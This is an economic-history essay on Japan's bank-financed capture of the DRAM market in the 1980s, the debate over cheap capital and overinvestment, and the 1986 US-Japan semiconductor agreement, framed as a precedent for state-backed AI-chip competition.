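# Japan's bank-financed DRAM build-up of the 1980s as a precedent for state-backed competition in AI chips

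## How Japanese firms took the memory-chip market, 1976 to 1985

In the first half of the 1980s, Japanese electronics companies took most of the world market for DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the standard chip for a computer's working memory, from the American companies that had created it. Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022) and several other accounts largely credit Japanese banks, whose cheap loans and patience let Japanese firms build more factories than their American rivals could afford. People now cite the episode as a lesson for governments that want to back their own AI-chip makers.

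### Why memory chips come in gluts

A DRAM stores each bit of data as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. The industry names each generation by its capacity, so a 64K chip holds about 64,000 bits and a 256K chip holds four times as many. Chips of the same generation from different makers do the same job, so buyers choose on price, reliability and delivery. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin 1996) described the market as close to perfect competition. DRAMs made up only about 7 percent of American semiconductor purchases in 1985.

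A DRAM factory costs nearly the same however many chips it makes. The National Research Council's *Semiconductors* (1992) put the cost of a plant for 4-megabit DRAMs, a later generation, at about $350 million, excluding research and design. A DRAM plant typically makes one design with minor variations, while a microprocessor plant may make 20 or 30 designs. The DRAM maker therefore gets large economies of scale but has little else to make when the price falls.

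Costs also fall with experience. At the start of a new generation, many of the chips on each silicon wafer do not work, and engineers learn to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. A common way to write this learning curve is c(n) = c(1) × n^(−b), where c(n) is the cost of the nth chip and b measures how fast the firm learns. Every doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by the same fraction. If that fraction is 20 percent, a firm that makes its millionth chip for $10 will make its two-millionth for $8 and its four-millionth for $6.40.

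Even when a chip sells below its current cost, producing it moves the maker down the learning curve and makes next year's chips cheaper to produce. A loss today can therefore be a sensible investment, provided the firm can afford it and its rivals are not all doing the same. Jeffrey Hart (1987), in *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute*, attributed the price collapse of 1985 to this logic and to overcapacity.

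The overcapacity comes from delay. A new factory takes a year or more to build and equip, and longer to reach good yields. Competing firms all order new factories when chips are scarce and expensive, and the factories open at about the same time, whatever demand is by then. Most of the money has already been spent, so each maker does better to keep running as long as the chips on another wafer sell for more than the small extra cost of making it.

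### The contestants

The leading Japanese makers, NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba, Fujitsu and Mitsubishi Electric, were large groups that also made products such as computers, telephone equipment or televisions. According to Hart, chips sold to outside customers brought in less than 20 percent of NEC's revenue and less than 10 percent at the other big Japanese producers. The share is higher when it includes chips they made for their own products. Craig Parsons's *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry* (1999) reports company data in which chip output in 1980 equalled 6 percent of total sales at Mitsubishi and 31 percent at NEC.

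Most of their American competitors were merchant firms, which make chips mainly to sell to others. Hart puts chips at over 80 percent of sales for National Semiconductor, AMD and Mostek, and over 65 percent for Intel and Fairchild. Only Texas Instruments and Motorola, at 30 to 40 percent, were at all like the Japanese groups. IBM was the world's largest chip producer but made chips for its own machines.

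As the National Research Council pointed out, a diversified Japanese group could pay for a chip factory with profits from its other businesses. Some of the investment that looks like patient bank lending may therefore have been funded by profits from products such as television sets.

### Market share, generation by generation

Japanese firms got their first opening when demand for standard memory chips in the United States jumped at the start of 1978 and American makers could not meet it. In 1979 IBM added to the demand when it began buying memory on the open market, and Japanese firms added capacity faster than American ones. By the end of that year, Japanese firms had 43 percent of the American market for 16K chips.

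Later figures look even more dramatic, but they do not all measure the same thing. *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, gives market share for all DRAMs, as Irwin does, while Hart's best-known numbers each cover a single generation of chip.

| Date | Japanese share | What it is a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1979 | 43% | 16K chips, US market | Hart |
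| End of 1981 | almost 70% | 64K chips, open part of the US market | Hart |
| 1986 | over 90% (estimate) | 256K chips | Hart |
| 1978 | under 30% | all DRAMs | Irwin |
| 1986 | about 75% | all DRAMs | Irwin |
| 1987 | 80% | all DRAMs | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan |

The single-generation shares are higher than Japan's share of all DRAMs because Japanese firms were strongest in the newest chips. Irwin reports that the American share of all DRAMs fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986.

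Outside memory, the shift was smaller. By Hart's figures, Japan's share of open-market sales of all integrated circuits rose from 24 percent in 1978 to 46 percent in 1986. If one also counts the chips that IBM, AT&T and others made for their own use, Japan had only 27 percent of world output in 1985, compared with 67 percent for the United States.

### Who built more

Parsons's data cover each firm's spending on plant and equipment but exclude research. They include all chips, and memory was only around 30 percent of Japanese output at the end of the decade, so they are an imperfect guide to spending on DRAM factories. The table shows total spending for the five leading Japanese firms and for five American ones: Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments, National Semiconductor and AMD.

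| Year | Japanese five, ¥ billion | Share of their chip output | American five, $ billion | Share of their chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 103 | 15% | no full data | no full data |
| 1981 | 140 | 17% | no full data | no full data |
| 1982 | 188 | 20% | no full data | no full data |
| 1983 | 345 | 26% | no full data | no full data |
| 1984 | 619 | 30% | 1.97 | 22% |
| 1985 | 392 | 25% | 1.20 | 18% |
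| 1986 | 178 | 11% | 0.82 | 12% |

At the 1984 exchange rate of about 238 yen to the dollar, the five Japanese firms spent $2.6 billion on plant and had chip output worth $8.7 billion. The five American firms spent just under $2 billion on plant and had chip sales of $8.8 billion. The Japanese firms therefore invested about a third more, although the two groups' chip businesses were almost the same size. Including seven smaller Japanese makers brings Japan's total plant spending to ¥886 billion, or $3.7 billion.

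The trade publication Tech Monitor reported a much larger figure, $6,080 million, for investment by twelve Japanese companies in 1984, but the exchange rate it used seems to have inflated the total. Every dollar figure in the article converts to a round number of yen at 125 to the dollar, roughly the 1988 rate, which suggests an original sum of ¥760 billion, or $3.2 billion at the 1984 rate. Hart puts plant spending by chipmakers in general that year at $6 billion, which fits the lower Japanese total plus the American one. At $6.1 billion, Japanese spending would have been three times the American firms' $2 billion, but the true ratio was less than two to one.

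The timing of investment also does not fit the simplest version of the patient-money story, in which bank finance let Japanese firms build steadily through the bad years. American firms expanded rapidly in the boom too. Intel raised its capital spending from $145 million in 1983 to $388 million in 1984. When the slump came, the five Japanese firms cut capital spending by 37 percent in the first year and the American firms by 39 percent. By 1986 the Japanese firms had cut by 71 percent from the peak and the American firms by 58 percent.

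### Causes other than money

Japanese firms made better memory chips than their American rivals. In 1980 Richard Anderson, a Hewlett-Packard executive, reported publicly in Washington that chips from the company's Japanese suppliers failed far less often than those from its American ones. House, a Hewlett-Packard veteran, remembers this as the key testimony. He also credits one of the company's test instruments with much of the improvement in yields that carried Japanese firms past Mostek, the early leader in 16K chips. As a company veteran, he may overstate the instrument's role. But reliability and yield are linked, because a cleaner, more uniform process gives fewer failures in the customer's machine and more saleable chips per wafer. Higher quality therefore lowered costs as well as pleasing buyers.

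Hart adds that Japanese firms automated chip assembly early, while American firms sent that work to low-wage plants in Southeast Asia. He doubts this difference mattered much, since the American companies that kept pace also had overseas plants. He puts more weight on the close ties between Japanese chipmakers and their equipment suppliers.

The home market helped too. Japanese makers of video recorders and other consumer electronics bought chips in large numbers, and the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications favoured domestic suppliers, which helped those suppliers lower their costs as they gained production experience, much as military orders had earlier done for American firms. Japan formally opened its chip market in 1975, but American producers had only 11 percent of it in 1984, against 55 percent of the European market, according to figures Irwin quotes from the American industry's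 lobby. Irwin thinks much of the gap reflects the structure of Japanese industry, in which the largest chip users also made chips and bought from one another under long-standing arrangements.

Irwin lists the strong dollar among the American handicaps, since it made American chips expensive abroad and Japanese chips cheap in the United States. The exchange rate can explain part of what happened after 1981, but it doesn't explain Japan's first breakthrough well, because the dollar was weak against the yen in 1978 and 1979, when Japanese firms took 43 percent of the 16K market.

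Japanese companies had also built their industry on licensed American patents, and in the 1970s they still relied on American production equipment. From 1976 to 1979 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which ran Japan's industrial policy, organised a joint research project with the telecommunications ministry and the main chipmakers. Its subject was very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology for making chips dense enough for the next generation of computers. An earlier project had failed because its planners did not foresee American advances, so this one concentrated on manufacturing processes and circuit design. The participants spent a good part of the budget on American manufacturing and test equipment, took it apart to see how it worked, and tried to develop improved versions that Japanese suppliers could build. They made large advances in printing circuit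 patterns on silicon. They also pooled their results, so no firm had to pay for the same research twice.

Hart calls the project crucial. He draws on Michael Borrus, James Millstein and John Zysman, who argued in a 1982 study for the Joint Economic Committee of Congress that the government played a strong role. Part of his evidence is that investment by Japanese chipmakers rose from $116 million in 1977 to $420 million in 1979, while the project was running. Irwin disagrees. He says people sympathetic to the American industry have "wholly exaggerated" MITI's role, and he points instead to the firms' access to capital and to American weaknesses, though he does not argue the point at length.

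The sequence proves little, since the American shortage of 1978 fell in the same years and would have drawn investment anyway. Parsons's data also offer slight support for Irwin's view. Oki Electric, which Hart does not list among the project's participants, made DRAMs and nearly quadrupled its chip output between 1980 and 1984, while the five big firms roughly tripled theirs. Oki started from a low base, though, and could buy the better Japanese equipment that the project had encouraged. The project probably brought Japanese manufacturing skill forward by some years, but it was a research programme, and the companies still had to find the money for the factories.

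### The slump of 1985

Between 1981 and 1984, American shipments of microcomputers grew fivefold. In 1985 they fell by 8 percent, just as factories built during the boom were starting production. Late that year, one research firm estimated that world demand for chips was only about 40 percent of capacity.

A 256K DRAM cost $38 in January 1984, $14 in January 1985 and $2.10 in January 1986. Part of the first year's fall was the usual decline in a new chip's production costs as manufacturers gain experience. The second year's fall of 85 percent was too steep for experience alone to explain, because if costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, a drop that large takes more than eight doublings.

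The American industry lost about $1 billion in 1985 and shed 55,000 jobs. Japanese firms suffered similar losses and layoffs, according to Irwin, and NEC's chip output fell from ¥590 billion to ¥450 billion. The Japanese firms stayed in the DRAM business, but every American merchant firm left except Texas Instruments and Micron, a small memory specialist in Idaho. Most of those that left turned to other chips, but Mostek collapsed. United Technologies, an aerospace group, had paid $345 million for 93 percent of Mostek in 1980, and the French company Thomson-CSF bought the whole firm five years later for $70 million.

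The big Japanese groups could absorb losses in their chip divisions. Parsons's tables show that all five, as whole companies, made a profit after tax every year from 1985 to 1987. Those accounts don't show whether support from other divisions or from the banks did more to keep them in the memory business. Among American firms, size and wealth did not consistently determine which ones stayed. Mostek's rich parent gave up and the diversified Motorola left, while Micron survived with little business besides memory.

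American firms blamed dumping, the sale of Japanese chips below cost. Irwin's evidence points mostly to other causes. He cites a federal working group that in 1987 attributed three quarters of the fall in American companies' 1985 revenue to weaker overall demand and one quarter to lost market share. He also notes that Japan's share of American chip consumption fell from 12.3 percent in 1984 to 9.8 percent in 1986. But the consumption figures cover all semiconductors, and American firms did far worse in DRAMs than in chips generally. The working group may also have measured demand by the value of chips sold. If so, it counted the price collapse as weak demand, including whatever part of the collapse came from the new factories of 1983 and 1984. Japanese firms had built more of those factories, but Intel and Texas Instruments had been building too.

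## How bank credit paid for new factories, and how much it explains

Miller's *Chip War* traces the chipmakers' credit to Japanese households, which saved a lot and kept much of the money in banks. The banks had so much on deposit that they lent at low rates and kept lending to chipmakers that were losing money, so the chipmakers could keep building factories while they waited for competitors to give up. Miller thinks this did lasting damage, because cheap capital "encouraged chipmakers to think less about profit and more about output". He calls the result "government-backed overinvestment".

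Japan had ample savings to lend. In 1980 its net national saving, which includes saving by companies and governments, was 18 percent of GDP, compared with 6 percent in the United States, according to figures in David Meerschwam's *The Japanese Financial System and the Cost of Capital* (1991). But these figures don't show who got the loans or on what terms. Miller claims that Japanese capital was cheap and that it was patient, meaning that its providers accepted years of poor profits without pulling out, but there is better evidence that it was patient than that it was cheap.

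### Why the banks kept lending

Borrus, Millstein and Zysman reported in a 1982 study for Congress that Japanese chipmakers had debts equal to 150 to 400 percent of their equity, the shareholders' stake in the company. The figure for American chipmakers was 5 to 25 percent.

Borrowing as heavily as Japanese companies did is normally dangerous, because a company owes interest even in bad years, whereas it can skip a dividend. Borrus and his co-authors gave several reasons why Japanese banks accepted the risk. Several banks shared the lending to each company, so none faced the whole loss. They also owned shares in their borrowers, so they gained when the borrowers grew. Irwin notes that American law prohibited this arrangement. If a borrower got into trouble, the banks reorganised it instead of foreclosing, and the main bank, the one that lent the most, was expected by custom to lead the rescue.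 Many large companies also belonged to a keiretsu, a group of firms that owned shares in one another and had long-standing trade ties, often around one big bank.

Finally, the banks believed that the state would back them. Meerschwam traces this belief to their postwar ties to the authorities, who held interest rates below the market level, so companies wanted to borrow more than the banks could lend. The banks had to choose which companies to lend to, and officials influenced the choice. The big city banks lent more than their deposits covered and borrowed part of the difference from the Bank of Japan, which regularly reviewed their balance sheets. Retired officials often took senior jobs at the banks. A bank could therefore reasonably assume that the authorities would not let loans they had implicitly approved go badly wrong.

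Heavy borrowing also let companies grow faster. If a company issues no new shares and keeps its ratio of debt to equity constant, its sales can grow only as fast as its equity:

g = ROE × (1 − p)

Here g is the growth rate, ROE is profit as a share of equity, and p is the fraction of profit paid out as dividends. Suppose a company makes a profit, after interest, of 3 percent of its assets and keeps two thirds of it. It can grow by 4 percent a year if equity is half of its assets, and by 10 percent if equity is a fifth. The chip output of the five big Japanese firms grew much faster than that, by about 32 percent a year between 1980 and 1984. At ordinary profit rates, a chip division growing that fast needed money from the rest of the company or from new outside finance.

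### What cheap capital was worth

For the claim that capital was cheaper, Borrus and his co-authors relied on a different source, a 1980 study of the semiconductor industry by Chase Manhattan Bank. Chase concluded that Japanese chipmakers could accept lower returns on their investments than American ones because their cost of capital was lower. A company's cost of capital is the return it must earn to satisfy its lenders and shareholders together.

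The usual argument for a Japanese advantage was based on debt. Lenders generally accept a lower return than shareholders, so a company that borrows more seems to pay less for its capital overall. Suppose lenders everywhere charge 8 percent and shareholders want 16 percent. A company financed 80 percent by debt then needs to earn 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 16 = 9.6 percent, and a company financed 20 percent by debt needs to earn 14.4 percent.

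This calculation leaves out the higher return that shareholders demand when more debt makes their shares riskier. Under the Modigliani–Miller theorem, a standard result in finance, that higher return cancels out the saving from using more debt, unless there are taxes or bankruptcy costs. Japanese banks' readiness to rescue borrowers would have reduced the expected costs of bankruptcy, which is one of Meerschwam's explanations for the high debt. The banks' patience may therefore have made capital somewhat cheaper, but high debt alone doesn't prove this.

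A lower cost of capital would have mattered more as chipmaking came to require more plant. By the figures in the 1982 study, a chipmaker needed $1 of plant for every $15 of yearly revenue in the early 1970s, and $1 for every $2.50 by the time of the 64K chip. If American investors had required a return ten percentage points higher than Japanese ones, a gap chosen purely for illustration, the extra return on that plant would have equaled about 0.7% of yearly revenue in the early 1970s and 4% by the time of the 64K chip.

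| | Early 1970s | 64K generation |
|---|---|---|
| Plant needed for $100 of yearly revenue | $6.70 | $40 |
| Yearly value of a ten-point gap | $0.67 | $4.00 |
| As a share of revenue | 0.67% | 4% |

An advantage worth four percent of revenue is useful in a commodity business, and it could also affect which companies build plants. A $40 plant expected to earn $6 a year returns 15 percent, which is enough for a company that needs 10 percent but not for one that needs 20. Cheap capital could therefore have led Japanese firms to build plants that American firms in the same market turned down.

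The $4 saving from cheap interest would not have been enough to get a company through 1985, though. Irwin reports that the memory-chip market shrank by 60 percent as prices collapsed. For a company that kept its market share, $100 of revenue would have fallen to $40, and the lost $60 equals fifteen years of the $4 saving. The company could recover a little by buying fewer materials, but most of the cost of making DRAMs is fixed. It needed a bank or a profitable division elsewhere in the group to cover the loss. The ability to survive losses may therefore have mattered more than cheap interest.

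### Whether capital was really cheaper

Albert Ando and Alan Auerbach (1985), in *The Corporate Cost of Capital in Japan and the U.S.*, tested the claim on 19 American and 21 Japanese companies. They added each company's pre-tax profit to its interest payments and divided the total by the market value of its debt and shares. Over a long enough period, this return should come close to what investors required. They used this measure rather than simply comparing interest rates because the two countries had different tax rules and financial institutions.

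For 1966 to 1981, the median was 10.3 percent in the American sample and 9.5 percent in the Japanese one. Adjusting for how Japanese firms account for severance pay eliminated the gap. Profits were then corrected for inflation, which distorts the recorded cost of equipment and inventories and reduces the real burden of debt, and returns then looked slightly lower in Japan. But the result reversed when the cost of Japanese equity was measured by stock-market returns instead of corrected earnings. The study also found that neither lower corporate taxes nor the tax advantages of borrowing were likely to explain whatever gap there was.

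Their sample includes four Japanese companies that made chips and one American merchant firm. These are the averages for 1966 to 1981, with the severance-pay adjustment but before the inflation corrections to profits:

| Company | Debt as a share of debt plus equity | Pre-tax return to capital |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 52% | 7.0% |
| Fujitsu | 38% | 7.8% |
| Toshiba | 65% | 8.2% |
| Oki Electric | 55% | 7.3% |
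| National Semiconductor | 10% | 7.4% |

The Japanese companies had far more debt, yet some of their returns were higher than National Semiconductor's and some were lower. This is weak evidence against a large gap, because the comparison includes only one American chipmaker and the measure works badly for fast-growing companies, whose share prices reflect profits that investors expect years later.

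The debt figures are also less extreme than those in the 1982 study, which ranged from 150 to 400 percent of equity. Toshiba's debt works out at 187 percent of its equity, NEC's at 110 percent and Fujitsu's at 62 percent, so only Toshiba's falls within that range. Part of the difference probably comes from valuing equity at market prices, which usually gives a higher figure than the balance sheet.

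American executives were often sure that capital was cheaper in Japan, but some compared the wrong numbers. Ken Olsen, president of the computer maker Digital Equipment, complained in 1989 that nobody could compete while paying 10 to 12 percent interest. Meerschwam points out that Olsen seemed to confuse nominal interest rates with real ones, which allow for inflation. A 12 percent loan when prices rise by 8 percent a year and a 7 percent loan when they rise by 3 percent both cost about 4 percent in real terms.

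Chip executives also disagreed. Joseph Morone and Albert Paulson interviewed senior executives at 15 American firms in four industries for *Cost of Capital* (1992). Five thought the cost of capital was a serious handicap, eight did not, and two were in between. Texas Instruments, which still made DRAMs, had calculated that American chipmakers' cost of capital was about 75 percent higher than their Japanese rivals'. Its chairman, Jerry Junkins, said the problem was worst in a downturn, when a company had to keep investing to stay in the business. Gordon Moore, the chairman of Intel, which had stopped making DRAMs, called the cost of capital a "second-order effect". He didn't think financial models were much use when prices could fall by 90 percent in nine months.

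Both men had reasons for their views. Junkins was asking the government to make capital cheaper, and Moore's company had moved into products where technical leadership mattered more. Morone and Paulson found that the executives who worried least about the cost of capital tended to run financially stronger firms that led their markets in technology. At least by the end of the decade, an American firm could evidently find patient partners too. Morone and Paulson describe how Texas Instruments got around the problem of capital costs. The Italian government offered nearly $700 million in cash, tax incentives, cheap loans and infrastructure towards an expansion that included a DRAM plant, and the Taiwanese company Acer agreed to put up 75 percent of the capital for another.

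### Where the chipmakers' money came from

The rationed lending that Meerschwam describes belongs mainly to the years from 1945 to the mid-1970s, before the DRAM contest began. He thinks it started to break down after the 1973 oil shock. His figures for Japanese companies outside finance show the change:

| Source of funds | 1970–74 | 1982–85 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 47% | 37% |
| Retained profits and depreciation | 33% | 49% |
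| Shares and bonds | 6% | 8% |

The city banks also came to depend less on the Bank of Japan, whose loans fell from about 6 percent of their liabilities in 1970 to under 2 percent in 1980. Equity rose from 18 percent of Japanese manufacturers' total funding in 1976 to 28 percent in 1984.

The chipmakers followed the same trend. *Capital Financing Strategies Of the Japanese Semiconductor Industry* (*California Management Review*, 1985) reports that several major Japanese chipmakers had cut their debt-to-equity ratios sharply since March 1977. So they reduced their reliance on debt in the same years that they overtook the Americans. This fits poorly with the simple version of Miller's story, but it does not rule out heavy bank lending, since a company's debts can grow while its equity grows faster.

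Some of the borrowing may not have come from banks. *How Japan Lost its Semiconductor Industry* (2012), a slide presentation by the market-research firm VLSI Research, says that DRAM makers paid for their expansion in the early 1980s with bonds, but gives no amounts. By Meerschwam's figures, the share of Japanese industrial bonds bought by banks fell from 56 percent in 1970 to 14 percent in 1985. If the chipmakers' bonds were typical, most of that money came from other investors. Bondholders are also less patient than a main bank, because they expect repayment on a fixed date. VLSI Research adds that the chipmakers were reluctant to seek new funds beyond their keiretsu banks, so the bank ties evidently still mattered to them.

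None of these sources separates spending on DRAM factories from the rest of a company's spending. A group like NEC raised money for the whole company and pooled its bank loans, bonds and profits from other products. Saying that any one of these paid for the factories is therefore partly an accounting choice.

### Whether bank ties helped in bad years

A bank that supplied less of the money could still matter if it stood ready to help in a crisis. Takeo Hoshi, Anil Kashyap and David Scharfstein tested this idea in *The Role of Banks in Reducing the Costs of Financial Distress in Japan* (1990). Among Japanese companies that had run into financial trouble, those in industrial groups went on to invest and sell more than those outside, as did companies outside the groups that had strong ties to a main bank. A company with many scattered lenders has trouble renegotiating its debts because each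 lender hopes the others will make the concessions. A main bank has more at stake and knows the borrower better, so it can organise a rescue.

Irwin cites this work for his judgement that bank ties "probably" let Japanese chipmakers weather downturns much better than American ones. That seems reasonable, but evidence about troubled companies in general may not apply to the big chipmakers. The five leading chipmakers stayed profitable as whole companies through the slump, so they did not need rescuing. Bank support could still have affected them indirectly, by making managers more willing to take risks in the boom because they knew help was available.

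In *The Fable of the Keiretsu* (2002), Yoshiro Miwa and Mark Ramseyer argue that keiretsu never had any economic substance, and that Marxist writers looking for "monopoly capital" invented them. The most widely used list of keiretsu grouped companies by which financial institutions lent to them. Miwa and Ramseyer found that the members owned only trivial stakes in one another, and that membership was a poor guide to whether a company had a main bank. Statistical studies that sort companies by such lists may therefore measure very little.

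Meerschwam, by contrast, treats shareholdings between companies as a sign of real ties. He cites Bank of Japan data showing that these holdings rose from 18.6 percent in 1966 to 27.1 percent in 1974. But the figures cover the whole country, and companies could have held that many shares without concentrating them in their own groups. If Miwa and Ramseyer are right, the comparison between group members and outsiders is much weaker evidence. The finding about outsiders with a strong main bank depends less on the lists of group members. For the chipmakers, the practical question is what their own banks did for them in 1985 and 1986, which loan records would show better than a membership list.

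### Whether the firms overinvested

A company overinvests when it builds capacity with an expected return below its cost of capital. Investing more than a rival may simply be good judgement. The Japanese firms certainly invested more, but it is harder to show that they overinvested.

Surveys of Japanese managers partly support Miller. In one that Meerschwam cites, Japanese companies rated market share as their most important goal, at 4.8 on a ten-point scale, and return on investment at 4.1. American companies rated return on investment at 8.2 and market share at only 2.4. In another survey, from 1986, just 11 percent of 87 major Japanese corporations used discounted cash flow, the standard method for checking whether a project's future earnings justify the cost of capital. A company that skips this check can overinvest without noticing. But 41 percent used the payback method, which measures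 how soon a project returns the money spent on it. This method is crude but not lenient, since it favours projects that pay quickly. Both surveys also cover Japanese industry in general, not chipmakers specifically.

The chipmakers' behaviour fits less well with Miller's description of managers who had stopped thinking about profit. By 1986 the five leading firms had cut their capital spending more deeply than their American rivals. The learning curve could also make output a sensible goal. Kenneth Flamm (2024), in a review of *Chip War*, criticises Miller for never considering how learning curves and economies of scale shaped the industry.

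Miller infers overinvestment largely from the later fall in Japan's share of the DRAM market, from 90 percent in the late 1980s to 20 percent in 1998. But a factory that was a sound investment when it was approved can still lose money because of an unforeseen recession or a new competitor. Gluts also arise without cheap credit, and American firms with supposedly expensive capital had joined the building boom. Overinvestment is a plausible inference from the later losses, but to show that it happened and that cheap credit caused it, one would need the forecasts that Japanese boards saw when they approved the plants of 1983 and 1984, and the return they required.

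## The trade conflict and the decline of Japanese memory makers, 1985 to 2012

In June 1985, as memory prices collapsed, American chipmakers complained to the US government that Japanese buyers shut out American chips and that Japanese makers sold their own too cheaply. Similar complaints had failed in 1982. By 1985, Congress was angry about the trade deficit, and the Reagan administration wanted to show that it could open foreign markets.

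### The cases of 1985

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' lobby, filed the market-access petition on 14 June under Section 301, a US law that allows retaliation against unfair foreign trade practices. Its main evidence was the low American share of Japan's chip market. Irwin thinks the case was weak. The SIA could name past Japanese barriers but no current ones, and by its own figures foreign firms already had nearly 20 percent of the Japanese market, excluding chips that Japanese groups made for themselves.

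Ten days later Micron accused NEC, Hitachi, Mitsubishi and Oki of dumping 64K DRAMs. The SIA never filed a dumping complaint itself, because members such as IBM bought memory chips and did not want to pay more for them. In September Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor brought a similar case over EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data when the power is off. In December the Commerce Department opened a case on DRAMs of 256K and above without waiting for a company to complain. Clyde Prestowitz, the official who proposed the December case, wanted bargaining leverage.

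The Commerce Department found an average dumping margin of about 21 percent on 64K chips and, provisionally, 40 percent on larger ones. These margins measure how far the American price fell below the department's estimate of full cost plus a profit of at least 8 percent, so they don't show that Japanese firms were losing money on each sale. The estimates could also be badly wrong. When Micron brought a similar case against Korean firms in 1992, the department first put Samsung's margin at 87.4 percent, using Micron's information. After Samsung supplied its own cost data, the figure fell to 0.74 percent.

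### What the 1986 Agreement required

Japan settled just before the final dumping rulings were due, and the two governments signed the 1986 Agreement on 2 September. The United States suspended the EPROM case and the case on larger DRAMs. In return, each Japanese exporter reported its costs to the Commerce Department, which set a minimum price for that company's American sales every quarter. A company with low costs got a lower minimum and could undercut its rivals.

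For other chips, including microprocessors, Japan's trade ministry, MITI, was to monitor costs and export prices. *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States of America* (1986), as circulated under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), sets out the method for calculating a chip's fair value. It starts with the average cost of making the chip, including depreciation and idle time, and adds at least 10 percent for general expenses, then a profit. With the minimum 10 percent for expenses and the 8 percent profit that American dumping law required, a chip that cost $2.00 to make would have a fair value of about $2.38.

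Such a formula suits memory chips badly because it is based on past costs, and memory chip costs fall quickly. If a firm's unit cost drops by 30 percent a year, a figure six months old is about 20 percent too high, even before profit is added. The floors also ruled out selling early chips below current cost to move down the learning curve. Langlois and Steinmueller, in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, note that Texas Instruments had pioneered this pricing in the 1960s and 1970s.

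The SIA also wanted higher prices outside the United States, because otherwise American computer makers would pay more for chips than their foreign competitors, and Japanese firms would send their cheap chips to Europe and Asia, where American chipmakers also sold. Japan promised "appropriate actions" to stop exports to the United States at prices below fair value, but for third countries it promised only to monitor costs and prices "as appropriate".

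The published text committed Japan to urge its firms to buy foreign chips. In a secret side letter, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that the foreign share of its market would rise to "slightly above 20 percent" within five years, and said it considered this achievable. American officials treated this as a promise, but Japanese officials denied that it was one. Both governments also said they fully intended to avoid programmes that would stimulate "inordinate increases in semiconductor production capacity".

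### Retaliation, and a second agreement

The first price floors were based on old production data, and by late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. Chips remained cheap in Asia, so smugglers bought them there and drove them into the United States from Canada or Mexico. The boot of a car held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 made one trip worth $50,000.

MITI had no legal power to make companies produce less, although it could hold up their export licences. In February 1987 it recommended a 10 percent cut in output. The SIA, which had demanded higher prices, accused MITI of creating artificial shortages. Meanwhile, the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of Oki Electric into selling DRAMs below the floor price in Hong Kong, and American officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators. The foreign share of Japan's market had barely risen,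 from 8.5 percent before the agreement to 8.6 percent at the end of 1986.

On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports, including computers, televisions and power tools. His administration said $135 million of the total was for dumping in third countries and $165 million was for the lack of progress on market access. The United States lifted the tariffs tied to dumping by November, after MITI's controls had begun to work, but kept the rest until 1991.

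The European Community objected that Washington and Tokyo were raising the price of chips in Europe. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled that Japan's monitoring of prices on exports to third countries broke GATT rules on quantitative restrictions. The panel did not find that the market-access terms discriminated against other countries.

American computer makers, led by IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem, organised against the price floors in 1989, and the second agreement, signed in June 1991, dropped them. It also moved the 20 percent figure into the public text, with the end of 1992 as the deadline, but described it as "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". The foreign share reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992 and fell to nearly 18 percent by the middle of 1993. Irwin attributes the rise to MITI's pressure on chip buyers and a larger American presence in Japan, and to a lesser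 extent to the weak Japanese economy. The agreement lapsed in 1996.

### How the price floors misfired

MITI could raise prices only by getting firms to make fewer chips. The price of a 256K DRAM, which would normally have kept falling, rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. A boom in computer sales was partly responsible. Prices were above the official floors by then, so the floors alone cannot explain the rise.

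The SIA blamed collusion that it said MITI had started among Japanese firms before the agreement. Langlois and Steinmueller reply that the American dumping cases had arguably prompted the first cutbacks, and that the agreement then gave MITI a formal way to enforce them. EPROMs could help test whether the price floors did most harm where Japanese firms had few competitors, since the floors covered EPROMs too but American firms still made them. Irwin sees no price bubble in EPROMs, which would support that idea, but Langlois and Steinmueller describe EPROM prices as following a similar pattern to DRAM prices, so the test is inconclusive.

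Japanese makers reportedly earned $1.2 billion (about ¥150 billion at the time) on 1M DRAMs in 1988, and Kenneth Flamm has put their total "bubble profits" at $3 billion to $4 billion. The five leading Japanese firms had spent ¥178 billion on plant for all their chips in 1986, a lean year, so the 1988 profit on one generation of memory could have covered most of that spending. Nobody has traced the profits to particular factories, but any account that credits bank lending for Japan's factories of the late 1980s has to allow for these profits too, which American trade policy had helped to create.

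American chip buyers bore much of the agreement's cost. Irwin cites a rough calculation by Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott in which buyers lost $1.2 billion, foreign chipmakers gained $835 million and American chipmakers gained $260 million. They calculated that the agreement added about 2,300 American chip jobs, at a cost to buyers of more than $500,000 per job. Another estimate Irwin cites suggests that computer makers lost one job for every job saved in DRAM production.

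Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* reports an estimate by Flamm that the agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer. This is hard to reconcile with the prices above. A computer with 640 kilobytes of memory, a common amount at the time, needed twenty 256K chips, so a rise of $1.30 per chip would add $26. Flamm may have used spot prices, which can rise much further than contract prices in a shortage, or compared actual prices with the lower prices buyers had expected.

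Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the agreement's price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry because it did not account for the learning curve. The floor guaranteed high profits to memory makers, about 90 percent of which were Japanese by his count. It also didn't apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy chips more cheaply than their foreign rivals. That advantage seems to have mattered little, since Japanese firms did not take over the computer market.

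### The case for the agreement, and the American recovery

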